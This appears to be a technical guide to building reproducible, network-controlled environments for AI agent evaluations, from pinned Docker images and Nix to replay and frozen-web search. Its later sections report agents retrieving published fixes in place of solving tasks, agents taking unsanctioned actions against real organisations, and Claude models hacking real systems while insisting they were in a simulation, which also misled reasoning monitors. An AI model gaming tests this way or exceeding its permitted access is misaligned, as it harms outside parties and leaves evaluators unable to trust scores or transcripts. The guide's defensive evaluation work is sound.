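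Suppose a tight memory limit halves an agent's chance of solving one task in a 100-task suite, from 10% to 5%. The suite's average score falls by 0.05 percentage points, which is too little to detect with any feasible number of runs. The evaluator is most likely to notice the problem by checking the failed transcripts for programs that the system killed, or by repeating that task hundreds of times with more memory.

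## Building the test environment so that others get the same files

Preventing package changes takes less work than detecting them by repeating a suite until a drop in the score stands out. Such environment drift affected 12 of the 28 faulty tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The goal is a reproducible build, one that others can repeat to get the same files, byte for byte. Making the build hermetic, so that it can use only its declared inputs, helps a lot but isn't enough by itself. For example, a hermetic build that writes the current time into a file will produce a different file on each run.

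### Why one recipe gives different files

Evaluators commonly build containers with a program called Docker, which follows a recipe in a text file, the Dockerfile. A first recipe for the web shop in task 37 might look like this:

```
FROM debian:latest
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y python3-pip sqlite3
RUN pip install --break-system-packages flask
COPY shop/ /srv/shop/
RUN sh /srv/shop/make-database.sh
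CMD ["python3", "/srv/shop/app.py"]
```

The first line picks Debian, a Linux distribution, as the base image. "Latest" is a tag, a label that the publisher moves to a new image with each release. The second line downloads Debian's current package index and installs whatever versions it lists that day. The third installs the current versions of Flask, a Python framework for websites, and of the packages Flask needs. Writing "flask==3.0.0" would fix Flask's version but not the versions of those other packages. The fifth line runs a script that might download a product list from the author's website and give each customer a random password, and the Dockerfile wouldn't show either step.

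Even two builds on the same afternoon will usually differ. Docker records when it created each file, the package manager writes dated logs, and files may enter the image in a different order. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) tested this by building one Dockerfile from each of 2,000 GitHub repositories twice with the same tools. Only 1,123 built successfully, and 30 of those (2.7%) produced identical images. Forcing all timestamps to a fixed value made another 209 match, but 884 still differed. Among the differing images that Solarin analysed, 78% had differences in formatting or file order, 43% in system logs, 37% in caches or databases and 20% in compiled programs. Because both builds ran on the same platform with little time between them, these figures include very little drift from moving tags and updated packages.

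### A build that stays the same

An evaluator can remove these causes one at a time:

1. Name the base image by its digest, which always refers to the same bytes.
2. Install system packages from a dated snapshot. Debian keeps an archive of its past package collections going back to 2005, with several snapshots a day, and the ordinary package manager can install from any of them once its expiry check is off. The archive has small gaps: a package with a very long filename broke the imports of 4 to 8 September 2019, and those snapshots are lost.
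3. Use a lockfile for packages in Python and other languages. It lists every package, including the indirect ones, with its version and digest. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classified 1,040 causes of Dockerfile failures and traced 65% to the application's own dependencies and build steps.
4. Fix the time, the locale and anything random. Many build tools use the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, if it is set, in place of the current time. The locale matters because it affects sorting order. Passwords and keys should come from a stored file, since generating them during the build makes every image unique. (Installing Debian's SSH server, for example, creates new keys.)
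5. Download all the inputs first, check their digests, and then build with the network off. A hidden download will then fail on the first day and not three years later.
6. Build the image on two separate machines and compare the digests. If they differ, tools such as diffoci and diffoscope list the files responsible.

Pinning exact package versions is less reliable than installing from a dated snapshot. The worked example in AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* pins the base image by digest and five packages by exact version, but installs the packages from Ubuntu's live archive. The build will fail when the archive drops one of those versions, and the packages' dependencies can change before then.

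With all six steps, the recipe for task 37 becomes:

```
FROM debian:bookworm-20230904-slim@sha256:<digest>
ARG SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH
ENV LC_ALL=C.UTF-8 TZ=UTC
COPY shop/ /srv/shop/
RUN --network=none --mount=type=bind,source=vendor,target=/vendor \
    cd /vendor && sha256sum --check SHA256SUMS && \
    apt-get install -y ./debs/*.deb && \
    pip install --break-system-packages --no-index --no-compile \
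        --no-cache-dir --find-links=wheels \
        --require-hashes -r requirements.lock && \
    sqlite3 /srv/shop/shop.db < shop.sql && \
    rm -rf /var/log/* /var/cache/ldconfig/aux-cache
CMD ["python3", "/srv/shop/app.py"]
```

The "vendor" folder holds the Debian packages from the snapshot of 4 September 2023, the Python packages, the lockfile and a finished database script with its passwords already chosen. The evaluator starts the build with a fixed value for SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH and sets the builder to rewrite file timestamps to match. The list of digests is in the same folder as the packages, so someone who can replace a package can also replace its digest. The suite's manifest therefore has to include the digest of the list. Two builds must match before the recipe can be considered reproducible, because a package's installation script may still write something unexpected.

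Keeping local copies also avoids outside package servers' limits on how often one user can download, which a large evaluation easily reaches. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* gives this as the reason for using local copies in seven Terminal-Bench tasks.

### The Dangerzone image

Dangerzone is an open-source program that processes untrusted documents inside a container. Its developers make the container image reproducible so that users don't have to trust the server that distributes it. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* explains the method with a smaller example, a Debian image with the compiler gcc.

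The first attempt used a base image from September 2023 and a fixed timestamp. Two builds a minute apart gave different digests, and diffoci showed that four logs and a cache differed. The developers also noticed that gcc had come from Debian's live archive. After they switched to the dated archive and deleted the logs and the cache, the digests matched. They then set up a nightly job to rebuild the image and compare its digest with the expected one.

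The job failed on February 20, 2025, because of a small bug in a new version of BuildKit, which Docker uses to build images, released that day. The bug added a field to the image's configuration that gave the processor variant as "v8". The files inside the container were unchanged, but the image's digest changed because it also covers the configuration. The developers reported the bug, and since it was fixed, the nightly build has produced the original digest again.

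The build program is therefore an input, and the manifest should list its version and digest. The developers have since published a tool that does the build with a fixed version of BuildKit. When they built the image with Podman, a rival to Docker, diffoci listed 847 lines of differences, mostly in the order of files. Frequent rebuilds also make changes like this easier to trace, and here the nightly job left only one day's changes to search. An auditor who first tried to rebuild the image a year later would have had a year's changes to search, and might have suspected tampering.

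### How often builds reproduce

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 builds from ordinary Dockerfiles less than two years after they had succeeded on GitHub, between July and October 2023. Only 3,836 (72%) still worked. The researchers had the original image for 1,116 of these, and in 4 cases every file in the new image had the same content as in the original. They could list the packages in both images for 1,096 pairs. The two images had the same packages, ignoring versions, in 573 pairs, and the same packages in the same versions in 70.

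They also checked whether Dockerfiles that followed common advice, such as naming package versions, had fewer packages change version. These Dockerfiles did, but the effect was weak, and the rules together accounted for about 12% of the variation. This doesn't contradict the procedure above, because the check covered only individual habits. A Dockerfile can name the version of every package it installs and still start from a base image that changes every month. The researchers suspect that changes in base images and system package managers obscured the effect.

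Results are much better for Nix, a package manager that treats each package as a function of its declared inputs: the source code, the compiler, the other packages it needs and the build script. As *Lila* (2026) explains, a cryptographic hash identifies each build recipe, so changing any input changes the identifier. Nix then builds the package in a sandbox that blocks access to undeclared dependencies. In *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), the same researchers rebuilt packages from 29 snapshots of the Nix collection, for a total of 1,321,000 builds. Nearly all the packages still built, and the share that were byte-for-byte identical rose from 35% in the early years to as much as 93% in 2024.

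Nix worked on the same principle throughout, so the principle alone can't explain the improvement. Compilers and other tools matter too. An earlier round of the study, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025), covered 709,816 builds. In June 2020, only 6% of Python packages were reproducible, because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled Python files. By April 2023, 98% were. The researchers also analysed packages whose builds differed and found a build date in about 15% of them.

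The Nix and Docker rates aren't directly comparable, because the Nix rate counts packages and the Docker rate counts whole images. If an image contained 100 packages and each had an independent 93% chance of matching, the chance of the whole image matching would be 0.93^100, or about 0.07%. Real images should do better, since the core packages most of them share are more reproducible than average. But an evaluator can't infer from the 93% that an image built with Nix will match.

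The 2025 study also took each package's source code and dependencies from Nix's central store of past builds, so it shows only that the packages rebuild while that store exists. Anyone who wants to rebuild a suite in ten years should keep a copy of its source code and dependencies.

### Choosing a tool

Guix works on the same principle as Nix. Bazel, an open-source tool from Google, requires the author to declare the inputs of every build step and can check each download against a digest. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A full virtual machine image contains the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, as well as the files.

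| Route | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned Dockerfile | The base image and every package that the author lists | Anything the author forgets, unless the network is off; the kernel | Updating digests by hand or with a tool |
| Nix or Guix | Every input, down to the compiler | Packages that still differ from build to build | Learning a new language and packaging unusual software |
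| Bazel | The declared inputs of each step | Compilers and files on the host, if the setup lets them in | Writing build rules for each component |
| Full virtual-machine image | The exact bytes, including the kernel | How anyone produced those bytes | Large files that are hard to inspect or change |

If 100 tasks already have Dockerfiles, pinning those is the least work. Nix is more attractive for a new suite, and it can still produce ordinary container images. Bazel makes most sense for a team that already uses it, but it is a poor fit for old programs with their own elaborate build scripts. A task that depends on a particular kernel needs a virtual machine, which the evaluator can build with Nix to keep a readable recipe for it.

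### Keeping the image or rebuilding it

An evaluator can skip this work by saving the finished images and giving them to anyone who wants to repeat the test. The recipient checks the digest and runs the same bytes. This is enough to find out whether a score is repeatable, even if the recipe no longer works. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a suite of tasks from hacking competitions held since 2011, provides ready-made images because the older tasks needed different setups from the newer ones.

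Somebody has to keep the images, though. Malka and colleagues traced 3,620 of the images from 2023 to where they were originally stored, and 2,079 were no longer available. An evaluator should therefore store the images in an archive that commits to keeping them, rather than rely on a public registry where the owner can delete them at any time.

An archived image also doesn't show what went into it. Suppose an auditor suspects that a developer made the shop in task 37 harder to break into than its published source code suggests. Running the developer's image will just reproduce the low score, but if the auditor rebuilds the image from the source, the digests won't match, which will expose the change. Rebuilding is also better for correcting a task, since editing a recipe is much easier than editing a finished image.

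A matching rebuild shows that the image came from the stated inputs, but not how those inputs were made. For the recipe above, they include Debian's base image and packages, which contain compiled programs. An auditor who distrusts them has to rebuild them too. This is often possible, as Malka and colleagues cite a reproducibility rate above 95% for Debian's packages. If an image can't be reproduced, a signed build record or a build inside a trusted execution environment can partly replace the rebuild, but the auditor must then trust the signer or the chip's maker.

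It is best to keep both the images and the means to rebuild them. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,276 images for 6,138 security flaws in open-source programs, one with each flaw and one with its fix, along with the software for rebuilding them.

### Old and vulnerable software

An update between two builds matters more in a cyber task than in most software, because it can remove the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit. A recipe that installs a vulnerable web server from a live archive will install the repaired version as soon as the distribution releases it. The build will still succeed and the server will still start, even though the task is now impossible.

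Naming the old version prevents this silent repair. Live archives tend to drop such versions, but dated archives keep them. Debian's *debootsnap* builds a system from a list of exact package versions, using the snapshot archive. Flaws in programs outside the distribution are harder to reproduce, because the programs' old build scripts download code from places that may no longer exist.

Mei and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale when they tried to reproduce software flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source programs with unusual inputs. In their comparison, 63% of the old vulnerable versions failed to build with existing methods. The standard tool returned the main program to its old version but used current versions of everything else, which fails for a program like ImageMagick, an image editor that relies on 15 components. Mei and colleagues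 set each component to its version from the time of the flaw. They also replaced missing downloads, of which there were only 53 over eight years of flaws because many programs relied on the same ones. With these changes they reproduced 81% of the flaws. CyberGym, a test of AI agents' hacking skills, draws on their collection.

Tasks from hacking competitions have a similar problem, since the organisers usually shut down their servers afterwards. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) lists seven tasks in Intercode, one of the suites in the international joint exercise, that need to connect to competition servers. Several of those servers no longer run. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that 26 of 210 tasks from the New York University benchmark needed changes. Nine had no Docker files, and the team wrote new ones for six of them. Another five lacked essential files, and the team couldn't restore any of these.

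Nix's package collection has a public history going back to 2003, so it is a good source of old flaws. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) uses it to recreate 56 of them in virtual machines. One is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaked the contents of a server's memory. Its recipe starts a server with OpenSSL 1.0.1e, a client and an attacker, each on its own machine. The client sends the server a secret number, the attacker runs a published exploit, and a script checks whether the number appears in the leaked data.

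Such a recipe can rebuild the whole system from the period of the flaw, or put only the vulnerable component into a modern system. Nguyen and colleagues used the second method for Heartbleed, because OpenSSL depends on little else. The choice can raise or lower an agent's score. A fully old system has other known flaws, so an agent may break in by an easier route than the intended one, while a modern system may have protections that make the old flaw harder to exploit than it originally was.

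Their automatic check is valuable for evaluations because a working exploit shows that the flaw is still there and reachable, whereas a matching digest shows only that the files are the same. Running the same exploit on a repaired version, where it should fail, guards against a check that always passes. These recipes are also becoming cheap to write. An inexpensive language model produced working ones for 60 of 110 recent flaws, at an average cost of $0.73 per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 12 of the successes by hand and found them all genuine. All 110 flaws had published exploits, and none were in kernels.

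### What identical files leave open

Containers use the kernel of the machine they run on. Two evaluators with the same image but different kernels have different environments, and a task about a kernel flaw may be solvable in only one of them. A virtual-machine image includes the kernel but still depends on the physical processor and the software that simulates the machine. Each processor type also needs its own image. The AWS example has one digest for Intel-compatible processors and another for ARM.

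Time and memory limits are usually set in the harness, not the image. Buchanan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the same tasks in two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the generic Terminus-2. At the standard time limit, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. More than half of all failed attempts at the standard limit had run out of time, so a slower machine could lower a score even if the files were identical.

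Timing can matter in smaller ways too. A few of the automatically written recipes in the NICE experiment passed their tests on the researchers' machines but then failed on the project's automated test server. The date is also a hidden input, because the same image will behave differently once a stored security certificate expires.

The image also doesn't pin the model or anything the agent downloads during the task. *Reproducible Agentic Environments System*, RAES's documentation for a format for describing agent environments, says the format doesn't guarantee equal outcomes or exact replay. A useful manifest therefore lists the kernel version, processor type, resource limits and run date along with the image digests.

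### Releases instead of a permanent freeze

Freezing an environment has drawbacks. Software from 2023 resembles real targets less each year, and solutions to the tasks spread online. Freezing also preserves mistakes. In one coding task, the recipe pinned a Python tool to a version that printed a warning about outdated features, and the grader treated the warning as a failure. The Laguna developers had to switch to an older version.

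The remedy is to freeze each release of the suite and publish changes as new releases. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a digest for every task and a public record of what changed. *WingBench* (2026), a test of agents that search for better designs, similarly requires rebuilt software to get a new fingerprint and version number and never silently replace the original. The machines that host the containers, however, should keep getting security updates, because an agent that is good at hacking may try to break out. The evaluator should record each resulting kernel change.

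Running the reference solutions regularly helps show when a new release is due. Buchanan and colleagues first had language models look for drift, but the cheaper models often disagreed about which tasks had it. Running the reference solutions was more reliable, since every case of drift the researchers identified had broken one. This method will still miss a change that hinders other solutions but leaves the reference solution working.

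A new release makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, so the evaluator should run the same models on both. Across the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, the best-fitting line was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

which turns an old score of 60 into about 64.5. It is tempting to convert every old result this way, but Claude Opus 4.6 in its developer's scaffold scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents did worse on the new version than on the old. Most of the repaired tasks were hard ones, so the repairs helped strong agents most.

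A score of 50% on one release of the test environment may represent a different level of ability from 50% on the next, so a model close to a danger threshold needs a fresh run on the new release, and the developer has to reconsider the threshold itself. Publishing both scores during the changeover makes it harder to pick whichever release gives the more convenient answer. Evaluators have to run hosted models on both releases before the provider withdraws them. They can also run the saved control model on every later release to compare scores that are years apart.

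## Running tests that need a network

A hermetic build controls what goes into the image, but not what the agent fetches during the run. The agent in task 37 may install a package, search the web for the shop's error messages or call an outside service. The image's digest doesn't cover the replies, which depend on what remote servers hold at that moment.

The model is usually reached over a network too, but that connection doesn't have to pass through the environment. With a harness like Inspect, which calls the model from outside the sandbox, an evaluator can cut the containers off from the network completely and still reach the model. UK AISI's sandboxing protocol separates network access from the agent's tools and from the difficulty of breaking out onto the host machine. A firewall around the containers can't block the web search that some model providers run on their own servers, because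 the results arrive inside the model's reply. The evaluator has to turn that feature off in the request.

There are roughly six policies to choose from, listed here from the most closed to the most open:

| Policy | What repeats | Realism lost | Can raise the score | Can lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Everything except the model | Tools, manuals and published exploits that an attacker would look up | No misleading pages to waste time on | Tasks that need a download become impossible |
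| Allow-list proxy | Which sites the agent can reach, but not their contents | Most of the web | A permitted site may hold the solution | A missing site blocks a sound approach |
| Dated package mirror | Package versions | Recent tools | An old package may have a flaw that offers an easier route | The agent expects newer versions |
| Recorded responses | Replies to requests in the recording | Every route that nobody recorded | The gaps steer the agent towards the route that worked | A missing reply looks like a failure |
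| Simulated services | The service's code and starting data | Pop-ups, delays and odd behaviour | The service is too forgiving | The service lacks a function that the agent needs |
| Live internet | Nothing outside the environment | Very little | Solutions are online | Pages vanish, and sites block automated visitors |

### Closed networks and allow-lists

A closed network is the easiest setup to repeat, but it can make a task unsolvable, as with the Intercode task in the joint exercise that required a file from the internet. The effect on other tasks depends on what they require. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 long engineering tasks, with and without search over a stored copy of the web, and found no measurable average difference. Few agents searched unless told to, but two models that were told to research earlier work first didn't measurably gain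 from it either. Reviewers traced 180 ideas from the web that ended up in a final product, and 132 of them also appeared in the same model's offline runs.

Factual questions give the opposite result. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one research agent answered 72.5% of a set of medical exam questions without search and 87.3% with it, although some of that gain came from finding the exam answers. Cyber tasks probably fall in between, since breaking into a custom-built web shop depends mostly on reasoning, while exploiting a known flaw in a named product depends more on published facts.

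If agents need packages, an evaluator can send all traffic through a proxy server that forwards only requests to approved sites. But approved sites can also leak solutions. CAISI gave agents internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that they could install what they needed. OpenAI's o3 read the current version of a project on GitHub, where someone had already fixed the problem. In other attempts, it installed the library's newest release with the package manager and read the source code. Leaving GitHub off the approved list blocks the first method but not the second, because agents need the package registry to install packages.

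A dated mirror closes this gap by offering only packages published before the fix, much as a dated snapshot does at build time. Unlike an allow-list, it also keeps package versions the same between runs. However, an agent trained on recent software may write commands for a version the mirror doesn't have and lose time on the errors.

### Why recordings run out

With record and replay, the evaluator saves every request and response during one run and serves the saved responses in later runs. This works for a program that always sends the same requests. But an agent chooses each request based on earlier replies and its own earlier output, so a small early difference leads to different requests later, as happened in the two Django runs.

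If each request is in the recording with probability p, and the requests are independent, the chance that the recording covers a whole run of n requests is pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 200, this is about 0.13, so about seven runs in eight will make at least one unrecorded request. For the recording to cover 90% of such runs, p would have to be about 0.9995. In practice, unrecorded requests cluster, since an agent that reaches one unrecorded page will probably ask for the pages it links to. For the same average p, the recording would then cover more runs completely, but the other runs would have many unrecorded requests.

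A replayed web request may not match the recorded one even if the agent repeats its actions exactly, because requests often contain the time or a session token, which differ on every visit. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann et al., 2026) describes a system at Apple that records websites for training agents. The system plays each recording back, finds which parts of the requests changed, writes rules for ignoring those parts, and then checks the rules with the network off. A rule that ignores too much will return the same page for two requests that should get different pages.

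Kar and colleagues kept a recording only if an agent could complete the task using it. That left 15,600 environments from a pool of tasks spanning 146,000 websites. The filter makes sense for training, but in an evaluation it would remove tasks that the recorded agent couldn't solve, which are often the ones that matter for a danger threshold. It would also favour agents that work like the recorded one.

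Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, measured how often replay works. They recorded calls to 993 online tools, such as weather services and package directories, and built tasks from the results. When an agent makes a call, their simulator looks for the same call in the recording. If there are only similar ones, a language model decides whether to return a recorded reply, write a new one based on the recorded replies, or return an error. Over 124,765 calls by a small model at various stages of training, the outcomes were:

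- 33.1% matched a recorded call exactly.
- 18.4% received a recorded reply that the language model judged equivalent.
- 13.8% received a newly written reply.
- 34.7% received an error.

Only about half of the calls therefore got a real reply, even though Lu and colleagues had excluded tools that require a login or whose replies depend on earlier calls. A practice server's replies during an attack do depend on earlier calls, so they would be harder to replay.

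Lu and colleagues argue that the errors do little harm, because each task came from a recorded sequence of calls and a correct solution shouldn't need calls far outside it. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls exactly matched that sequence, while in failed runs 66.8% departed from it substantially. They take this as evidence that the simulator doesn't leak answers to agents that leave the recorded sequence. The same pattern would appear if the simulator caused agents to fail when they took a different but valid route, and the two explanations are hard to separate without running the failed attempts on the live tools. Evaluators who use replay should at least count the misses in each run and report the success rate with and without the affected runs. Fetching missing replies from the live service would fill the gaps, but the run would no longer be repeatable.

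### Searching a frozen web

A search engine over a fixed collection of pages avoids most of these gaps because it can answer queries that nobody has tried before. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) stored pages for 89 research tasks in *Deep Research Bench*. The median number of pages per task ranged from about 10,000 to 111,000 across task types. They report that agents did about as well with the stored pages as on the live web. For the roughly one quarter of tasks that came from published research, they blocked the page that contained the finished analysis.

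The search program matters as much as the pages. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs a set of very hard factual questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% correctly with a traditional keyword search, 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings, and 59.9% with Google's live search. A frozen web can therefore give a score above or below the live one, and a manifest that lists only the documents omits the search program, which changed the score by 14 points here. Freezing also reduced the question set from 1,266 to 830, mostly because Chen and colleagues couldn't find or download pages that supported the answers to the rest.

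Later material can also get into a dated copy. Cole and colleagues set a cutoff of October 1, 2026, before they released their tasks, and agents that searched for solutions to the benchmark found nothing. In tests, the service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoff dates. But when whole search sessions were checked, 3 of 300 on research papers (1%) returned content that was too new or impossible to date, as did 1 of 300 on code libraries.

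They also had a model forecast 150 questions from a prediction market whose outcomes were already known. With the dated copy, its forecasts were as accurate as the market's prices at the cutoff. With live search limited only by publication date, it beat the market, evidently because some pages with old dates contained newer information. The dated copy doesn't reproduce how a search engine would have ranked pages at the time. It also slightly favoured papers and packages that became well known later, which gives the agent a hint about which ideas worked.

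### Simulated services

A simulated service can be ordinary software that the evaluator runs locally, like the web shop in task 37, or a language model that generates the replies. Local software is repeatable and keeps track of what the agent has done, but it is usually tidier than the real service. *WebForge* (2026) notes that self-hosted test sites lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that these sites offer few kinds of interaction. Kar and colleagues' best model solved 70.6% of new tasks on synthetic websites but only 34% to 39% on three live benchmarks. The tasks were different, so realism may explain only part of the gap.

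Language models can imitate services that nobody has time to rebuild, but they make mistakes. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), another model judged 26,716 simulated replies and found 96.0% valid. Among replies that depended on an earlier change, such as reading back a record the agent had edited, 88.7% were valid. If errors are independent, a run with ten such replies has a 30% chance that all of them are valid. The judged replies came from successful runs, where errors were probably less common than usual.

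Simulating the target of a cyber task with a language model is a poor choice. Whether an attack works depends on exact details of the software, and the model may report success because the request resembles attacks in its training data. A model could simulate the background, such as colleagues who answer email, while the systems that the agent has to break into run real software.

### The live internet

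Live websites change and disappear. *WebForge* cites a project that found 12% of a sample of web tasks had expired within a year. If that rate continued, about a third would be gone after three years. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that the correct answer to a task can also change, and that sites increasingly block automated visitors. A falling score may therefore reflect better bot detection rather than a weaker agent. Search can also mislead agents. Shi and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models often started with the right answer and replaced it with a wrong one from the web.

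Another problem with public tests is that their answers are online. Wang and colleagues sorted leaks into three types: search results that point to a copy of the benchmark, pages with the question but not the answer, and pages with both. In one older set of medical questions, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter. It answered 97.5% of these correctly, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which search results only pointed to a benchmark site. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

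Leaks raised scores by up to an estimated 4%. This figure is rough because it comes from comparing questions with and without leaks, on the assumption that both groups are equally hard. On two of the six benchmarks, agents succeeded less often on the questions with leaks, perhaps because they search longer when a question is difficult and so are more likely to find leaks.

### How often coding agents look up the fix

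The largest measured effect comes from Cursor, which sells a coding agent and has its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how the company used an AI auditor to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved rather than derived 63% of the successful solutions. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's stored history, which was included in the image and extended past the date of the bug report.

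Cursor then reran the benchmark under stricter rules, replacing the project's history with a single starting version and blocking all network traffic except requests to package registries. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 was 2.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 under the ordinary rules but 4.5 points behind under the strict ones.

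The auditor's 63% measures how common retrieval was, while the 14-point fall in the score is a better estimate of how much it mattered. If the audited transcripts are from the run that scored 87.1%, the agent solved about 637 tasks and retrieved the published fix for about 401 of them. Under the strict rules it solved about 103 fewer, so it could solve roughly three-quarters of those 401 tasks without the fix, even though it had looked it up.

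That estimate could be off in either direction. The strict rules also blocked documentation that an honest programmer would read, which would make the fall too large. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control, and an agent could still have found newer releases in the package registries, as o3 did in CAISI's tests. That would make the fall too small. Cursor changed the history and the network together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, and agents looked for fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

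Cursor has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public benchmarks, since it promotes its own private benchmark, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro. The strict score also fits OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An agent that copies the accepted fix can satisfy requirements that are missing from the instructions, which may be how some models scored well above 70%.

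In one case, the environment prompted the search. The task came from a 2019 bug report about jq, a program for processing data. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the copy of jq in the image because the image dated from after the fix. It concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Reproducibility alone would not have prevented this. The software in an image should also match the date of the task's scenario.

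### When finding things online is part of the ability

Blocking the web can also make a result less informative. Real attackers use search engines, download tools and read published exploits, and an agent that does this well is more dangerous than one that doesn't. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had allowed internet access in some cyber tests because it wanted to know what models can do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Jain makes a similar concession for coding tests meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a project.

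Under CAISI's definition of solution contamination, an agent cheats when it uses information that would not be available in the situation the test is meant to represent. If the question is whether a model can help someone attack servers that haven't installed last year's security update, a published exploit for that flaw is fair to use. If the flaw stands in for one that nobody has discovered yet, using the same exploit is cheating. A write-up containing the flag from an old competition is never fair to use, because real targets don't have flags.

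An evaluator can measure what an agent does with and without search by running the suite twice, once without web access and once with a dated copy of the web, and publishing both scores. The difference shows how much the agent gains from searching. A single score from an open network mixes the agent's own ability with its ability to search, and its meaning changes as more solutions appear online.

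Open access also puts other people at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately enabled internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and found no evidence of resulting harm. In some of the runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. The institute now requires justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

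An agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and agents in later runs found and used them. The later runs therefore had a different environment from the earlier ones. Their results were also no longer independent, although the usual formulas for random variation assume that they are. Resetting the containers between runs doesn't prevent this if agents can leave things outside them.

### A closed network that was open

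The UK institute knew that its network was open, but Anthropic didn't know that some of its own tests had internet access. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its old cyber evaluations for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, which the company groups into three incidents, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

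All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments from Irregular, an outside company. The prompt told the model it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected, so the models had no barrier to break through. Neither company noticed until the review. Anthropic concluded that it could have found the problem sooner by checking every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs, or reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly.

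The first review was incomplete because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts missed a set from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. They contained a fourth incident, in which a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also gained unauthorised access to real systems in January 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet use, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and no others as serious.

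Occasional checks of transcripts are a weak safeguard when incidents are this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of the original 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs. NIST recommends AI-based review because spot checks easily miss rare behaviour. But the open connection behind the incidents was there whether or not an agent used it, so a simple connection test from inside the environment could have found it before the first run.

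In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the prompt. By September it had revised this account, concluding that the models, especially Mythos 5, tended to explain away strong evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuit of the task. This makes transcripts less reliable as evidence. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. A log of network connections doesn't include the model's reasoning, so it avoids this problem.

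An ordinary manifest would not have revealed the mistake, because the images, the model and the grader could all have matched their digests while the machines were connected to the wrong network. Hardware attestation would have caught it only if the signed statement covered the network's configuration as well as the software.

### Testing and recording the network

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules that the company now follows and asks its outside testers to follow. Cyber evaluations run without internet access by default. The only outside connection allowed is to the model, the access keys stay outside the environment, and someone must verify this setup before every evaluation. A full procedure combines these rules with the lessons above and has four parts.

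The evaluator tests every way out of each container by setting up a server on the internet and trying to contact it from inside, using the same tools and permissions as the agent. The attempts should cover connections by domain name and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, through the proxy and around it. They should also include DNS lookups, which can carry data even when web traffic is blocked. The evaluator should also try to reach its other machines and the containers of other runs. The same test must succeed from a machine that is meant to be online, because otherwise a broken test looks like a closed network. The evaluator must test the containers on the machines that will host the evaluation, which may belong to a partner.

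Anthropic also advises having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should confirm that each task is solvable, since agents are more likely to stray when they cannot reach the intended target. The reference solution must therefore pass under the final network policy, not just on the author's laptop.

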